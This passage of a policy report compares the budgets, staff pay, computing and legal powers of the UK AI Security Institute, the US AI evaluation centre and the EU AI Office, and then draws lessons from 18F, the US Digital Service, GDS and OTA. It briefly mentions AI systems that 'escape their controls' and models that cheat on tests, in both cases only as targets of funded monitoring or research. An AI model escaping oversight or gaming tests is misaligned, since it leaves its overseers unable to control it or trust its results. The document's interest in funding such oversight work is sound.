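The government then changed course. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is half as much as AISI was already due to get over the four years to 2029–30. If the government spread the new money evenly over the three years from April 2027, AISI would have £100 million a year in total.

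### A four-year plan with yearly votes

The Treasury sets departments' budgets several years ahead in a spending review. The June 2025 review fixed DSIT's day-to-day budget up to 2028–29 and its capital budget up to 2029–30. AISI's share was £240 million, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported.

Parliament still has to approve the money each year, and it often does so late. DSIT published the memorandum on its 2026–27 request on 27 May, eight weeks after the financial year began. This causes much less trouble than a late budget in Washington, and British departments do not shut down while they wait, because Parliament votes part of the money in advance and a government with a majority in the House of Commons can count on getting the rest.

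The larger difference is that Congress can refuse or delay what the administration requests, while in Britain the ministers who write the budget normally control the vote on it. There was therefore little doubt that AISI would get Healey's £120 million once the Chancellor had announced it. That is about $160 million at $1.33 to the pound, ten times the increase the US centre has been waiting for since April, although the British money probably covers more than one year.

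A multi-year budget helps an evaluator sign contracts and hire people with some confidence about next year, but it can go out of date. The 2025 review gave AISI £60 million in each of four years, and even 2% annual inflation would cut the buying power of that sum by about 6% by the fourth year. Meanwhile, the cost of a thorough test was rising quickly. AISI got more money because ministers stepped in. An institute with less support from ministers might have had to wait for the next review.

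### Capital, running costs and the March deadline

DSIT has separate limits for day-to-day spending, such as wages and office costs, and for capital spending, which is meant to create something of lasting value. Research counts as capital, so much of AISI's budget is probably capital money, even when it pays scientists' salaries.

Departments generally need the Treasury's permission to move capital money into day-to-day spending. This can affect computing, because a chip the government owns is a lasting asset, while rented cloud time is used up. In 2026–27 DSIT switched £21.5 million from capital to day-to-day spending for cloud computing in its central functions. A research body may be able to count rented computing as part of its research, but other offices that rent instead of buying may need a budget change as well as a new contract.

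Britain has stricter rules than the United States on carrying over unspent money, at least for an office like the US centre. NIST can keep its research money until it spends it. A British department that expects to underspend can use a procedure called Budget Exchange to give up the money before the year ends and get the same amount back the next year, within limits and with the Treasury's agreement. In 2025–26, DSIT used this procedure to move £34.3 million for rural mobile coverage and £14.5 million for medicines manufacturing.

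The department has to spot an underspend in time to carry it over. DSIT set out its exchanges on 10 February 2026, seven weeks before the financial year ended on 31 March. If an AI company had postponed a model from March to April, AISI could have been left with testing money that it was too late to carry over. DSIT might still have found another use for the money, but that would not have paid for AISI's test in April.

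On the other hand, DSIT can move money between its programmes fairly easily during the year. It added £3 million to AISI's budget in 2025–26, several times the $500,000 that NIST could probably add to the US centre without notifying Congress. DSIT needs the Treasury's permission to take money that is "ring-fenced" for a purpose. AISI was not on the ring-fenced list in either of DSIT's 2026 memoranda, so the same freedom would let ministers take money away from it.

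### A civil service salary with a second salary on top

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical allowance", and most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, gives the full pay scale.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
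| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The base looks like an ordinary civil service salary, and the allowance brings the total closer to what an engineer could earn elsewhere. At level 7, the allowance nearly doubles the base. The jobs are outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists, on the grounds that they require deep expertise in frontier AI.

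The allowance also costs the government less than an equal raise in base pay, because AISI pays its 28.97% pension contribution only on the base. For someone at level 7, the contribution is about £21,600, compared with £42,000 if it covered the whole £145,000.

AISI's top technical salary is close to NIST's. At $1.33 to the pound, £145,000 is about $193,000, just under the $197,200 ceiling for most NIST scientists. British salaries are generally lower, so that salary is probably more competitive in London than it would be against offers from San Francisco. But AISI also has to compete with Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and with the London offices of the American companies.

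High salaries take up a fairly small share of AISI's budget. If AISI had 100 technical staff and paid each £145,000, salaries and pensions would cost £16.7 million a year, a little over a quarter of the £60 million planned for 2026–27. Employment taxes would add somewhat more.

AISI has other advantages in recruitment. It can consider applicants of any nationality for many technical jobs, allows hybrid working, and lets its staff publish their research. The US centre has stopped publishing, and federal staff have had to return to the office full time.

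In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a director at £100,000 to £162,500, so a new director at the bottom of the range could earn less than the most senior engineers. According to the advert, *Director AISI*, the institute had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical.

### The AI incubator in the same department

The rules that AISI works around still apply elsewhere in the British government. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, or i.AI, builds AI tools for civil servants. The government launched it in November 2023, the month AISI opened, and later moved it to DSIT. It joined the Government Digital Service in January 2025.

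The incubator began with 30 staff, and in February 2024 ministers promised to expand it to 70. It had just over 40 by September, according to PublicTechnology's *Incubator for AI grows to 40-plus staff* (2024). A minister told Parliament the next month that recruitment had stopped for the period before the general election and would "resume shortly" (Parallel Parliament, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). By June 2025 the incubator had 46 staff.

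That last figure comes from the Financial Times, which also obtained the incubator's spending through a freedom of information request, as Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025) reports. The incubator spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in 2024–25, and DSIT attributed the shortfall mainly to "delays in recruitment". Its staff earned £67,300 on average, almost twice the civil service median of £35,680 but only just above the bottom of AISI's technical scale.

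A shortage of applicants does not seem to fully explain the reported hiring problems. Recently advertised jobs had drawn nearly 250 applications, according to someone familiar with the matter. DSIT told the newspaper that it did not recognise the claims and that finding the best people could take time.

Unfilled jobs also account for less of the underspend than DSIT's answer suggests. Filling the 24 vacancies at £67,300 each would have cost about £1.6 million, or perhaps £2.3 million with pensions and employment taxes. Even the higher figure is only about a third of the £7 million left over. AI vacancies also accounted for only part of the underspend at NIST. In both cases, there may have been too few staff to plan and supervise the rest of the spending.

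AISI and the incubator have the same parent department and started in the same month, so the general rules of the British civil service are unlikely to explain why they grew differently. The comparison is imperfect because AISI had a larger budget, and an engineer may find it more exciting to test an unreleased frontier model than to build a tool that summarises consultation responses. But AISI could also pay much more, because the government chose to let it.

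DSIT has not offered AISI-level pay for all its AI jobs. In July 2025 it offered at most £79,440 for a head of ventures in its new Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies (Sifted's *UK offers ‘laughable’ £80k salary for leading role in AI sovereignty plan* (2025)). An AISI engineer at level 4, the second-lowest on the scale, earns more.

### Public supercomputers and rented cloud time

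DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees AISI dedicated access to the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers. AISI decides how to use its share. Other researchers have to apply for time, and the roadmap acknowledges that public machines are routinely oversubscribed. AISI can therefore start a large experiment without competing for time with climate modellers or drug companies.

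The government plans to increase the resource's capacity twentyfold between 2025 and 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. None of that has to come from AISI's £60 million research budget, so the budget understates the support AISI gets. The US centre also gets support from outside its budget, but no comparable computing resources.

The supercomputers are most useful for open-weight models and for AISI's own research into testing methods and safeguards. For most closed models, AISI has to connect to the developer's system, as the US centre does, and the supply of public chips does not affect how much use the developer allows.

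The government plans to buy commercial cloud time alongside the supercomputers for flexible capacity. British public bodies usually buy cloud services through G-Cloud, a catalogue of suppliers that have already agreed standard terms. A buyer writes down what it needs, compares the listed services and can place an order without holding a new competition. If no listed service is suitable, the buyer has to run a competition under the Procurement Act 2023. NIST faces a similar choice between an existing contract and a new one, so Britain's purchasing rules do not give AISI an obvious advantage.

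Britain seems more willing than the United States to accept help from AI companies. The October package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The lab is separate from AISI, but the government will depend on these companies for a biosecurity programme while also testing their models. A US agency would need a specific legal power to accept such a gift.

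Companies give AISI access to unreleased models voluntarily, and so far that access has been good. In June 2026 the government told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The same month, the US administration restricted foreign access to both models. Britain's testers therefore depend on the goodwill of American companies and, to some extent, of the American government.

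### The EU AI Office and its seven-year budget

The European Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024 inside its digital policy department. The office supervises AI models, but it also funds research, promotes the use of AI and helps national authorities apply the AI Act, so its total headcount is not comparable with the number of testers at AISI.

The EU plans its spending seven years at a time. Governments and the European Parliament settled the current plan, for 2021 to 2027, in December 2020. The Commission proposed the AI Act four months later, and lawmakers later added the rules for general-purpose models that give the AI Office most of its testing work. The Commission therefore had to fund the office largely from existing programmes. The initial sum for the whole office is usually put at €46.5 million.

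The EU passes a budget every year within the limits of its seven-year plan. If the budget is late, the Commission can generally spend one-twelfth of the previous year's amount each month, much like under an American stopgap. Money the Commission has not committed by the end of the year normally lapses. The next seven-year plan begins in 2028, and until then a large expansion of the office would probably mean spending less on something else.

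### Posts and pay in Brussels

The Commission planned for about 140 staff at the AI Office and had more than 125 in 2025, a smaller shortfall than the British incubator's. But the total is a poor guide to how many people can test a model, because many of the staff are lawyers, policy specialists and programme managers, and some moved from other Commission jobs.

The EU's yearly budget fixes the number of permanent posts in each grade, so the Commission cannot create a new one whenever it finds a good engineer. Instead, it has recruited many of the office's technology specialists as contract agents, whose jobs require funding but not a permanent post. Most contract agents of this kind can stay for no more than six years, and they normally have to be EU citizens. The citizenship rule excludes most British and American researchers, who make up a large part of this small field.

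Contract agents with a university degree start at €4,000 to €5,000 a month. Experienced recruits get more, and many foreigners get an extra 16% for living abroad. Staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, which makes the salary worth more than it looks. Even so, senior AI engineers would be hard to attract at these rates.

The Commission can pay more for a few senior jobs. In late 2024 it advertised for a lead scientific adviser to the AI Office at roughly €13,500 to €15,000 a month, or up to about €180,000 a year. AISI can offer its top rate to a specialist engineer with no management duties, while the Commission generally pays its best salaries to staff in senior grades.

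### Buying the expertise it cannot hire

The AI Office has turned to outside testers for some of its technical work. In the summer of 2025, the Commission invited bids for €9.08 million of technical assistance with AI safety, split into six lots. Five covered particular dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. The sixth was for software to test AI agents.

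The tender averages about €1.5 million a lot, which could pay for a small specialist team on each subject but hardly for a complete testing programme. Splitting the work into lots lets a biosecurity group bid without knowing about hacking. The office then needs its own technical staff to coordinate several contractors and check their results.

EU purchasing law also adds time. The Commission generally has to leave a large tender open for at least a month, assess the bids against published criteria and wait about ten days after announcing the winners before it signs. It started the purchase a year before its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026. Starting early was sensible for building tests in advance, but a purchase of this kind could not provide help within days if a worrying model appeared.

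The office also gets help with evaluation methods from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, which can formally warn the office about a dangerous model. Part-time advisers can improve a test, but they can't replace people who run tests every day.

### What legal access adds

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce its demands for information and access. It normally begins by asking a developer for documents. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious EU-wide risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the developer's API or by other technical means, including source code.

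A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, to restrict a model or take it off the EU market.

This would solve some problems that money cannot. If a company offered only three days with a model, the AI Office could insist on three weeks, while the US centre and AISI could only complain. The AI Office would also have less reason to fear losing access after a critical report.

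The power has limits. The AI Act makes the developers of the most capable models do their own testing and report on it, and the office then checks their work. It does not require companies to submit every new model to the office for testing before launch, so AISI's voluntary agreements may give it access to some models earlier. A legal order is also of little use without engineers who know what to ask for. A skilled team with good ordinary access to a model would learn more than an office that demanded the source code and had nobody to read it.

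### The three evaluators compared

| | US centre | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $10 million a year | £60 million planned for 2026–27, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | About €46.5 million at first, for all its work |
| Technical staff | No separate figure; NIST has 93 AI positions in all | More than 100, out of about 200 staff | A part of more than 125 staff (2025) |
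| Pay ceiling | $197,200 for most scientists | £145,000 for most technical offers | About €180,000 for the lead scientific adviser; much less for most specialists |
| Computing | Buys or borrows it | Guaranteed share of public supercomputers, plus cloud | Outside contractors and shared European machines |
| Legal access to models | No | No | Yes, enforceable since August 2026 |

### Different rules, or ministers who cared more?

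Britain's constitution gives AISI an advantage. Ministers can promise money and be nearly sure of delivering it, DSIT can add a few million pounds mid-year, and staff do not have to stop work because of a budget dispute. The US centre cannot get these benefits through good management, and they would matter even if both governments cared equally about testing.

But the rules do not explain why the gap is so large. Congress could have given the US centre $80 million in the same bill that gave it $10 million. NIST can carry money over more easily than AISI, has about the same ceiling on ordinary pay in dollars, and can buy cloud time in much the same way. With a budget like AISI's, the US centre would still have found some AI engineers too expensive, but it could have hired many more people and run longer tests.

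The strongest evidence that AISI had political backing is how it was treated compared with other units in DSIT. The incubator and the Sovereign AI Unit had to recruit from the same civil service with much lower salaries, while AISI got an exemption from the usual digital pay framework and a reserved share of the supercomputers. AISI has also been unusually close to the Prime Minister. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November 2026 and published the letter on AISI's website (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

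Critics of the rules could reply that AISI needed its exemptions because the ordinary rules do not work for this kind of office. The incubator's trouble filling its jobs supports that view. Support from the Prime Minister also takes effort to maintain, and a new one might have other interests. AISI has so far survived two changes of Prime Minister, including one change of governing party, though its planned budget fell before rising again.

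European lawmakers had the political will to pass a law with large fines and compulsory access, which neither Britain nor the United States has done. But they left the office to recruit under the Commission's usual grades, contract limits and citizenship rules, within a budget they had settled before the law existed. The office still came close to its planned number of staff, so the rules did not stop it from growing. They probably had more effect on whom it could hire.

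Political backing therefore seems to explain most of the difference in size between AISI and the US centre, partly because ministers used it to get around the pay rules. The AI Office has had more backing for a law than for a technical team. The new British money will put AISI's arrangements under more strain. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the October Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems that escape their controls. That unit may well want to hire the same engineers as AISI.

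## What do the histories of government digital units show?

The British AI incubator that had trouble filling its jobs is now part of the Government Digital Service, which Britain set up in 2011 to improve the government's websites and IT. The United States created two similar units in 2014, 18F and the US Digital Service. All three had to hire scarce technical staff under rules written for ordinary government offices. An older body, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, was closer to an AI evaluator because it wrote public reports about new technology.

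| Unit | Main source of money | Staff | Power over other offices' IT purchases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18F | Fees from client agencies | Mostly on terms of up to four years | None | Its parent agency closed it in 2025 |
| US Digital Service | Appropriations | Terms of up to four years | None of its own, but White House backing | The President turned it into the DOGE service in 2025 |
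| Government Digital Service | Cabinet Office budget | Civil servants and contractors | Could block large projects | It lost its political backing, then its veto |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Appropriations | A permanent core, plus outside experts | None | Congress stopped its funding in 1995 |

### 18F and the need to bill

The federal buying agency, GSA, launched 18F in March 2014. The team built websites and software for other agencies and helped them write better IT contracts, but it could not require them to use its services.

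18F had no appropriation. GSA paid its costs from a revolving fund that fees from other agencies replenish. 18F charged its clients by the hour and was supposed to repay its full costs, including overheads. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016) explains that GSA wanted a reliable source of money that would last from one administration to the next.

18F grew from 33 staff in April 2014 to 201 in March 2016 by using special hiring authorities that avoid the normal competition. About 93% of its staff were on fixed terms, usually two years with an option for two more, and almost 80% were in the top two grades of the General Schedule.

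Its income did not keep up.

| Fiscal year | Spent, $ million | Earned, $ million | Loss, $ million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2014 | 8.65 | 0 | 8.65 |
| 2015 | 31.76 | 22.26 | 9.50 |
| 2016, first nine months | 41.33 | 27.82 | 13.52 |
| **Total** | **81.74** | **50.08** | **31.66** |

The inspector general blamed over-optimistic forecasts, continued hiring and too little paid work. For fiscal 2016, managers forecast $84.18 million of revenue, three times what 18F earned in the first nine months. Staff spent only 48% of their time on billable work. The rest included 727 hours on 18F's branding, including a new logo, and almost 14,000 hours on blog posts, talks and other publicity. It also included holidays, sick leave and training, which any employer has to pay for.

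Low prices probably contributed more to 18F's losses than the inspector general's list suggests. 18F assumed in its forecasts that it could break even if staff billed 50% to 53% of their time. But raising the share from 48% to 53% would have added only about 10% to revenue, leaving a loss of more than $10 million in those nine months. To cover its costs with the same billable hours, 18F would have had to raise its prices by almost half, taking its top rate from $205 an hour to about $305. GSA had kept rates low to avoid putting off clients.

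Some managers were also relaxed about losing money. In one internal discussion, a GSA official asked whether it mattered if the fund lost another $2.5 million to bring 100 more talented people into government. GSA's leaders said new services often lose money at first.

Under the rules on agreements between agencies, each agreement took 35 to 65 days to complete. Clients often wanted help immediately, and 18F sometimes started work before the agreement was fully signed. In half of the 202 agreements that the inspector general checked, the start date came before the last signature, and in 50 of them staff had logged billable hours by then. GSA's lawyers warned 18F at least 22 times to wait. If a client never paid, GSA's revolving fund would have subsidised that client's work, which could illegally augment the client's appropriation. In a later inquiry, GSA concluded that it could lawfully use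 the fund in this way, but that the leaders of 18F's parent office had broken the law on work between agencies and committed "gross mismanagement".

In a survey for GAO's *Digital Service Programs* (2016), 23 of the 26 client project managers who gave an opinion on 18F were satisfied with its work. Their satisfaction did not guarantee that the unit could cover its own costs.

### Breaking even, then giving up on it

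By March 2020 18F had shrunk from a peak of more than 225 staff to just under 100, according to testimony that Federal News Network reported. The fixed terms may have made this easier, because GSA could let appointments expire. 18F came close to covering its costs in fiscal 2019. In FedScoop's *Outgoing director Angela Colter reflects on her highlights with 18F*, Colter said it would have succeeded without that year's government shutdown. If she was right, a rule that stopped other agencies from spending also deprived 18F of its best chance to show that it could cover its costs.

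The need to break even affected which work 18F took on and whom it employed. Ashley Owens, who later led the unit, told staff in 2021 that it had been signing agreements "to keep folks billable" and had cut jobs that did not bring in fees. It had hired for whichever projects came in, an approach she called "scattershot", and had avoided keeping anyone without a paying project. Nextgov's *GSA’s Tech Shops Face $30M Deficit After Priority Change Last Year* (2022) quotes her remarks from a team meeting.

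That autumn, 18F's parent office stopped treating cost recovery as a priority. Its director, David Zvenyach, thought the pressure to bill was burning people out, and Congress had just given the fund that supported many of the office's programmes $150 million in pandemic relief money. In the first ten months of fiscal 2022, after managers had put delivery ahead of fees, the parent office spent $65.9 million and earned $35.5 million, so it needed outside money to cover the $30.4 million gap. These figures cover several programmes and do not show how 18F itself performed. Zvenyach still thought agencies should pay for some services, because paying gave them a stake in the project.

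Eaves, an academic, and Hartley, a co-founder of 18F, view the funding model more favourably. In *Learning From the Legacy of 18F* (2025), they argue that the loan gave staff time to notice problems that many clients shared and build tools to solve them, such as the hosting service Cloud.gov and a standard set of designs for federal websites. Some of the apparent loss in 2016 was therefore probably an investment, although the accounts did not separate spending on useful tools from spending on new logos. Eaves and Hartley also say that the need to keep selling sometimes kept 18F away from the most important work.

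The claimed savings are hard to check. Eaves and Hartley credit one 18F tool, which lets officials compare contract prices, with saving "hundreds of millions" of dollars, but give no calculation. A convincing estimate would need to show what agencies would have paid without the tool. Output is a safer measure. GSA (2024) counted 455 completed projects for 34 agencies in ten years.

Selling services can also tempt an office to exaggerate. In 2023 the inspector general found that GSA had misled agencies by telling them that Login.gov, a sign-in service 18F had helped create, met a NIST identity-checking standard that it did not meet. Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025) attributes this to 18F, but by then another part of the parent office ran the service.

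### Why GSA closed 18F

GSA dismissed the roughly 85 people at 18F by email on the night of 28 February 2025. Thomas Shedd, the official in charge, described the unit as "non-critical" and said the order had come from the top of GSA and the administration. GSA was trying to halve its spending and telling agencies to cut "non-essential consulting".

Saving money alone does not convincingly explain why GSA closed 18F. 18F had no appropriation to return to the Treasury, and its clients could spend their fees on other contractors. If 18F was still losing money in 2025, GSA could have raised prices or cut jobs, as it had before 2020.

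The evidence of a political motive is stronger. In early February, Elon Musk, then an adviser to the President, replied to a social media post that called 18F "far left" and criticised its work on Direct File, the government's free tax-filing website. Musk wrote that the group had been "deleted", Newsday reported. Former staff have appealed, arguing that GSA dismissed them for their perceived politics. The appeal was still pending in March 2026, according to a statement by former 18F staff (2026).

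The fee model shaped which projects 18F chose and whom it could hire, and poor management made its losses worse. Neither problem required GSA to close the unit, but GSA did so 11 years after it opened and several years after it had nearly broken even. The revolving fund meant that 18F didn't have to seek money from Congress each year, but GSA controlled the fund and could still close the unit.

### The US Digital Service

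The White House set up the US Digital Service in August 2014, after the disastrous launch of HealthCare.gov, the government's health insurance website. It was part of OMB and sent small teams to rescue failing IT projects. Eaves and Hartley compare it to the Marine Corps because it sometimes arrived uninvited, whereas 18F waited for a client to ask. When agencies knew it had White House support, it did not need a legal veto over purchases.

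Congress funded the U.S. Digital Service through an OMB technology account, so the unit could choose projects without first finding someone to pay for them. Its *USDS 2016 Impact Report* (2016) ranks the criteria for that choice, starting with what would do "the greatest good for the greatest number of people in the greatest need", followed by cost-effectiveness and then the chance to reuse a solution elsewhere. A unit that depended on fees would have struggled to keep to that order, because the people in greatest need do not choose which consultants an agency hires.

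The freedom came with weaker accountability. All nine project managers who gave GAO an opinion in 2016 were satisfied, but GAO found that the unit had set performance measures for only one of its goals. OMB generally agreed with GAO's recommendation to fix this, but said in 2022 and again in 2024 that it planned no further action. It preferred to report on individual projects, which are easier to describe than the programme's overall effect.

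In 2021 Congress gave the US Digital Service $200 million in pandemic relief money. The *Federal IT Operating Plan* (2022) says it was available through fiscal 2024. Matthew Cornelius, a former Senate committee aide, complained in Federal News Network's *Time to turn the government's tech startup into a grown up* that this was more than twice the total of the unit's earlier appropriations. He said its leaders would not give his committee a straight answer about how many people they employed or what they planned to spend. Cornelius had supported the money at first and worked with the unit on several projects, so he was not simply an opponent, but he gives only one side of a dispute between Congress and the White House.

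The unit's large temporary appropriation also left it needing other funding when the money ran out. For several years, the appropriation had let it avoid 18F's model of charging agencies. Even before 2025, however, the unit was moving towards charging them for more of its work, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration gets less tech funding than requested in new bicameral bills* (2026).

On his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order that renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, moved it out of OMB and made its head report to the White House chief of staff (*Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"*, 2025). The unit kept its job of modernising software, but its staff also became part of a campaign to cut federal jobs, contracts and regulations.

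The change did not require an act of Congress because the unit had not been created by one. Its existing staff, money and position in the White House made it a convenient base for DOGE, a quite different operation. The change had already happened when Congress took up the fiscal 2026 budget. The House proposed $5 million specifically for DOGE, while the Senate proposed $8 million for the technology account without mentioning DOGE, Nextgov reported.

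Most of the technical staff soon left. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) identifies 127 people who had held posts as digital service experts or consultants since the changeover, of whom only 20 were still there on 16 January 2026. Posts at the unit last no more than four years, so some would have left anyway. If the end dates had been spread evenly, about 32 terms would have expired in a year, compared with 107 departures. GAO did not find out why each person left, but fixed terms alone are unlikely to explain so many.

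The US DOGE Service still exists. Its temporary offshoot closed on 4 July 2026, as the order required, but the Service said in April that it was hiring, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog finds scant records of DOGE ethics training, financial disclosures*. An organisation can therefore continue to exist while losing most of its experts and its original purpose.

### Britain's veto over bad IT

The Government Digital Service (GDS) had a power that neither American unit had. Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur, advised the British government in 2010 to put one central team in charge of its websites and let that team direct online spending. Francis Maude, the minister for the Cabinet Office, set up GDS in 2011 and hired Mike Bracken from the Guardian newspaper to run it. The Cabinet Office paid for GDS from its own budget, and GDS recruited designers and engineers as both civil servants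 and contractors.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) had a veto that came from the Treasury's control over public spending. Departments can normally spend up to certain limits without seeking approval. The government lowered those limits for technology, and departments needed Cabinet Office approval to exceed them. GDS examined their plans as part of that process. The threshold was £5 million for much IT spending and far lower for new public websites. A department that went ahead without approval would have broken the spending rules, and its most senior official might have had to explain this to Parliament.

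In 2014 the government began requiring departments to have an exceptional reason for signing any IT contract worth more than £100 million, and it stopped them from extending old contracts automatically. These rules helped GDS break up very large deals with a few suppliers. GDS also took over the G-Cloud catalogue.

GDS's best-known achievement was GOV.UK, which replaced hundreds of separate government websites with one. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported in *Digital transformation in government* (2017) that spending controls had cut departments' digital and IT costs by an estimated £1.3 billion over the five years to April 2016.

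Savings from a veto are difficult to measure. The usual method compares what a department first asked to spend with what it spent after the review. This can count money as saved when the department only delayed a project, or asked for too much because it expected a cut. A better estimate would also subtract the value of any useful projects that GDS stopped. The £1.3 billion is good evidence that the controls changed behaviour, but weaker evidence of how much taxpayers gained.

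GDS had much less success when it tried to make departments use its own product. Its power to block bad contracts did not help it build something that departments wanted. GDS expected 25 million people to have accounts with Verify, its online identity service, by 2020. By February 2019 only 3.6 million did, and fewer than half of the people who tried to prove their identity online succeeded. The tax authority kept its own sign-in system. GDS cut its estimate of Verify's benefits from £873 million to £217 million, and the National Audit Office said in its *Investigation into Verify* (2019) that it could not reproduce even the lower figure.

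GDS's influence started to fade in 2015. Maude left the Cabinet Office after the May election, and Bracken left a few months later with several senior colleagues. The new leaders preferred to persuade departments, and GDS began to review departments' plans in advance instead of fighting over individual projects. A lack of money does not explain the decline, since the government promised GDS £450 million in November 2015. In 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee concluded that the loss of Maude and Bracken had slowed progress.

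The government gave the spending controls to a new office in 2021, then merged that office back into GDS in January 2025. The Treasury rules that made the veto possible stayed in place throughout, but ministers decided how forcefully to use it. Maude was willing to offend other ministers by blocking their projects. When later ministers were unwilling to do so, GDS had little authority of its own.

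This is relevant to the EU AI Office, which can fine a company that refuses it access to a model. The Office's legal power is much stronger than GDS's, but someone still has to be willing to use it against a large company or over a government's objections.

### The office that Congress stopped paying for

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members wanted technical advice from outside the executive branch. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. Congressional committees requested studies, which OTA's staff wrote with help from contractors and panels of outside experts. The reports set out options and left the choice to Congress.

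OTA published about 750 reports and papers on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. As part of Congress, it could hire without going through the executive branch's competitive civil service process, and it kept a core of permanent staff who knew the subjects and the committees. By the end it employed around 200 people, including temporary staff, and cost about $22 million a year.

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own costs. The House voted at one stage to keep a smaller version of the Office of Technology Assessment, but the final spending law gave it only enough money to close. It shut on 29 September 1995.

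A full OTA study often took 18 months or more, so a report could arrive after Congress had voted. Critics said OTA repeated work by other congressional agencies. Some Republicans thought it favoured Democrats, especially after it published sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence programme.

OTA's defenders credited its review of a Social Security computer purchase with saving $368 million, enough to run the office for more than 16 years. That figure gives OTA all the credit for the reduction in the purchase, although GAO or a committee might have found the same problems. But OTA was so cheap that even a small share of the savings could have covered a good part of its costs.

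Because OTA depended on yearly appropriations, its opponents could easily close it by leaving its money out of a bill, without repealing the 1972 law or proving that its work was bad. They did so for political reasons. Congress cut GAO's budget by about a quarter in the same period but kept GAO open. OTA was smaller and had fewer supporters, and closing it was a convenient way for Congress to show that it was cutting its own spending.

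The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment is still in force. House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart the office in fiscal 2020, but the final spending law did not include the money. By then the Government Accountability Office had set up a larger team to assess technology, so Congress recovered some of the lost capacity after more than 20 years.

### Which lessons apply to an AI evaluator

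These four cases are not a fair sample of technical units in government, because people write much more about units that had famous successes or dramatic endings than about offices that did adequate work for 30 years. The cases show how a funding or hiring rule can cause trouble, but not how often it does.

An AI evaluator differs from the digital units because its main product is public knowledge. When 18F built a website, one agency got it and could reasonably pay for it. Suppose a study of whether a new model helps people make chemical weapons costs $3 million, and ten agencies would each gain $1 million from knowing the answer. The study is worth $10 million to them together, but none of them would buy it alone, and each would prefer to read the results after another agency had paid. OTA's funding is therefore a better model for this work than 18F's, even though OTA lost that funding.

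An evaluator could still sell some of its work. CISA might pay for hacking tests, and a department might pay to find out whether a chatbot was safe for its staff to use. But such jobs could crowd out the evaluator's other work. To earn $5 million a year, half its present budget, the US centre would need about 24 people if it charged 18F's old top rate of $205 an hour and could bill for 48% of staff time. Even at $300 an hour, it would need about 17. That would take up most of the staff the administration wants to add.

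The clients would choose what those people tested. A department would probably want a test of a product it was about to buy, using its own documents. It would have much less reason to pay for testing an unreleased model, or for research into how models cheat on tests. 18F would have recorded that research as non-billable time, and managers trying to break even would have been under pressure to cut it. Charging AI companies instead would create a conflict of interest, because the tester's income would depend on the companies it tests.

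Fees provide a useful check because a client that gets nothing of value can stop paying. An evaluator funded by appropriation needs another way to show that its work is worth the money. The US Digital Service never found one that satisfied GAO, and NIST's count of published reports can't measure the centre's work while the centre cannot publish. Outside experts with access to the private reports could judge a sample each year without revealing anything dangerous.

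Short appointments have a greater drawback for AI testing than for web design. They helped 18F and the US Digital Service attract people who did not want a government career, and they may attract AI engineers for the same reason. But an evaluator has to compare this year's model with last year's. If the people who built the earlier test have left, their successors may not know why they chose a particular time limit or excluded a result. None of the audits of these units measured the harm from losing such knowledge, so its size is uncertain. The centre could reduce the risk by putting permanent staff in charge of the main tests and hiring engineers for shorter periods to improve them.

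The history of the US Digital Service is most relevant to the centre's position in government. The Commerce Department created the centre without an act of Congress and has since changed its name and mission twice. Some of its officials were due to move to the White House in October. The US Digital Service was also based there, with excellent access but very little protection. A future president could keep the centre's budget, staff and test equipment but use them for another purpose, such as promoting American models abroad. A founding law would make that harder, although OTA had one and Congress still closed it after 23 years by leaving it out of a spending bill.

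## Could fees, national laboratories or a new legal status free evaluators from these limits?

The US centre hires civil servants and spends a yearly appropriation, but a government can organise testing in other ways. Applicants' fees fund the Patent and Trademark Office, and contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories. Members of Congress have proposed a law to establish the centre in statute, and three of the leading AI companies are planning their own standards body.

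### Fees from AI companies

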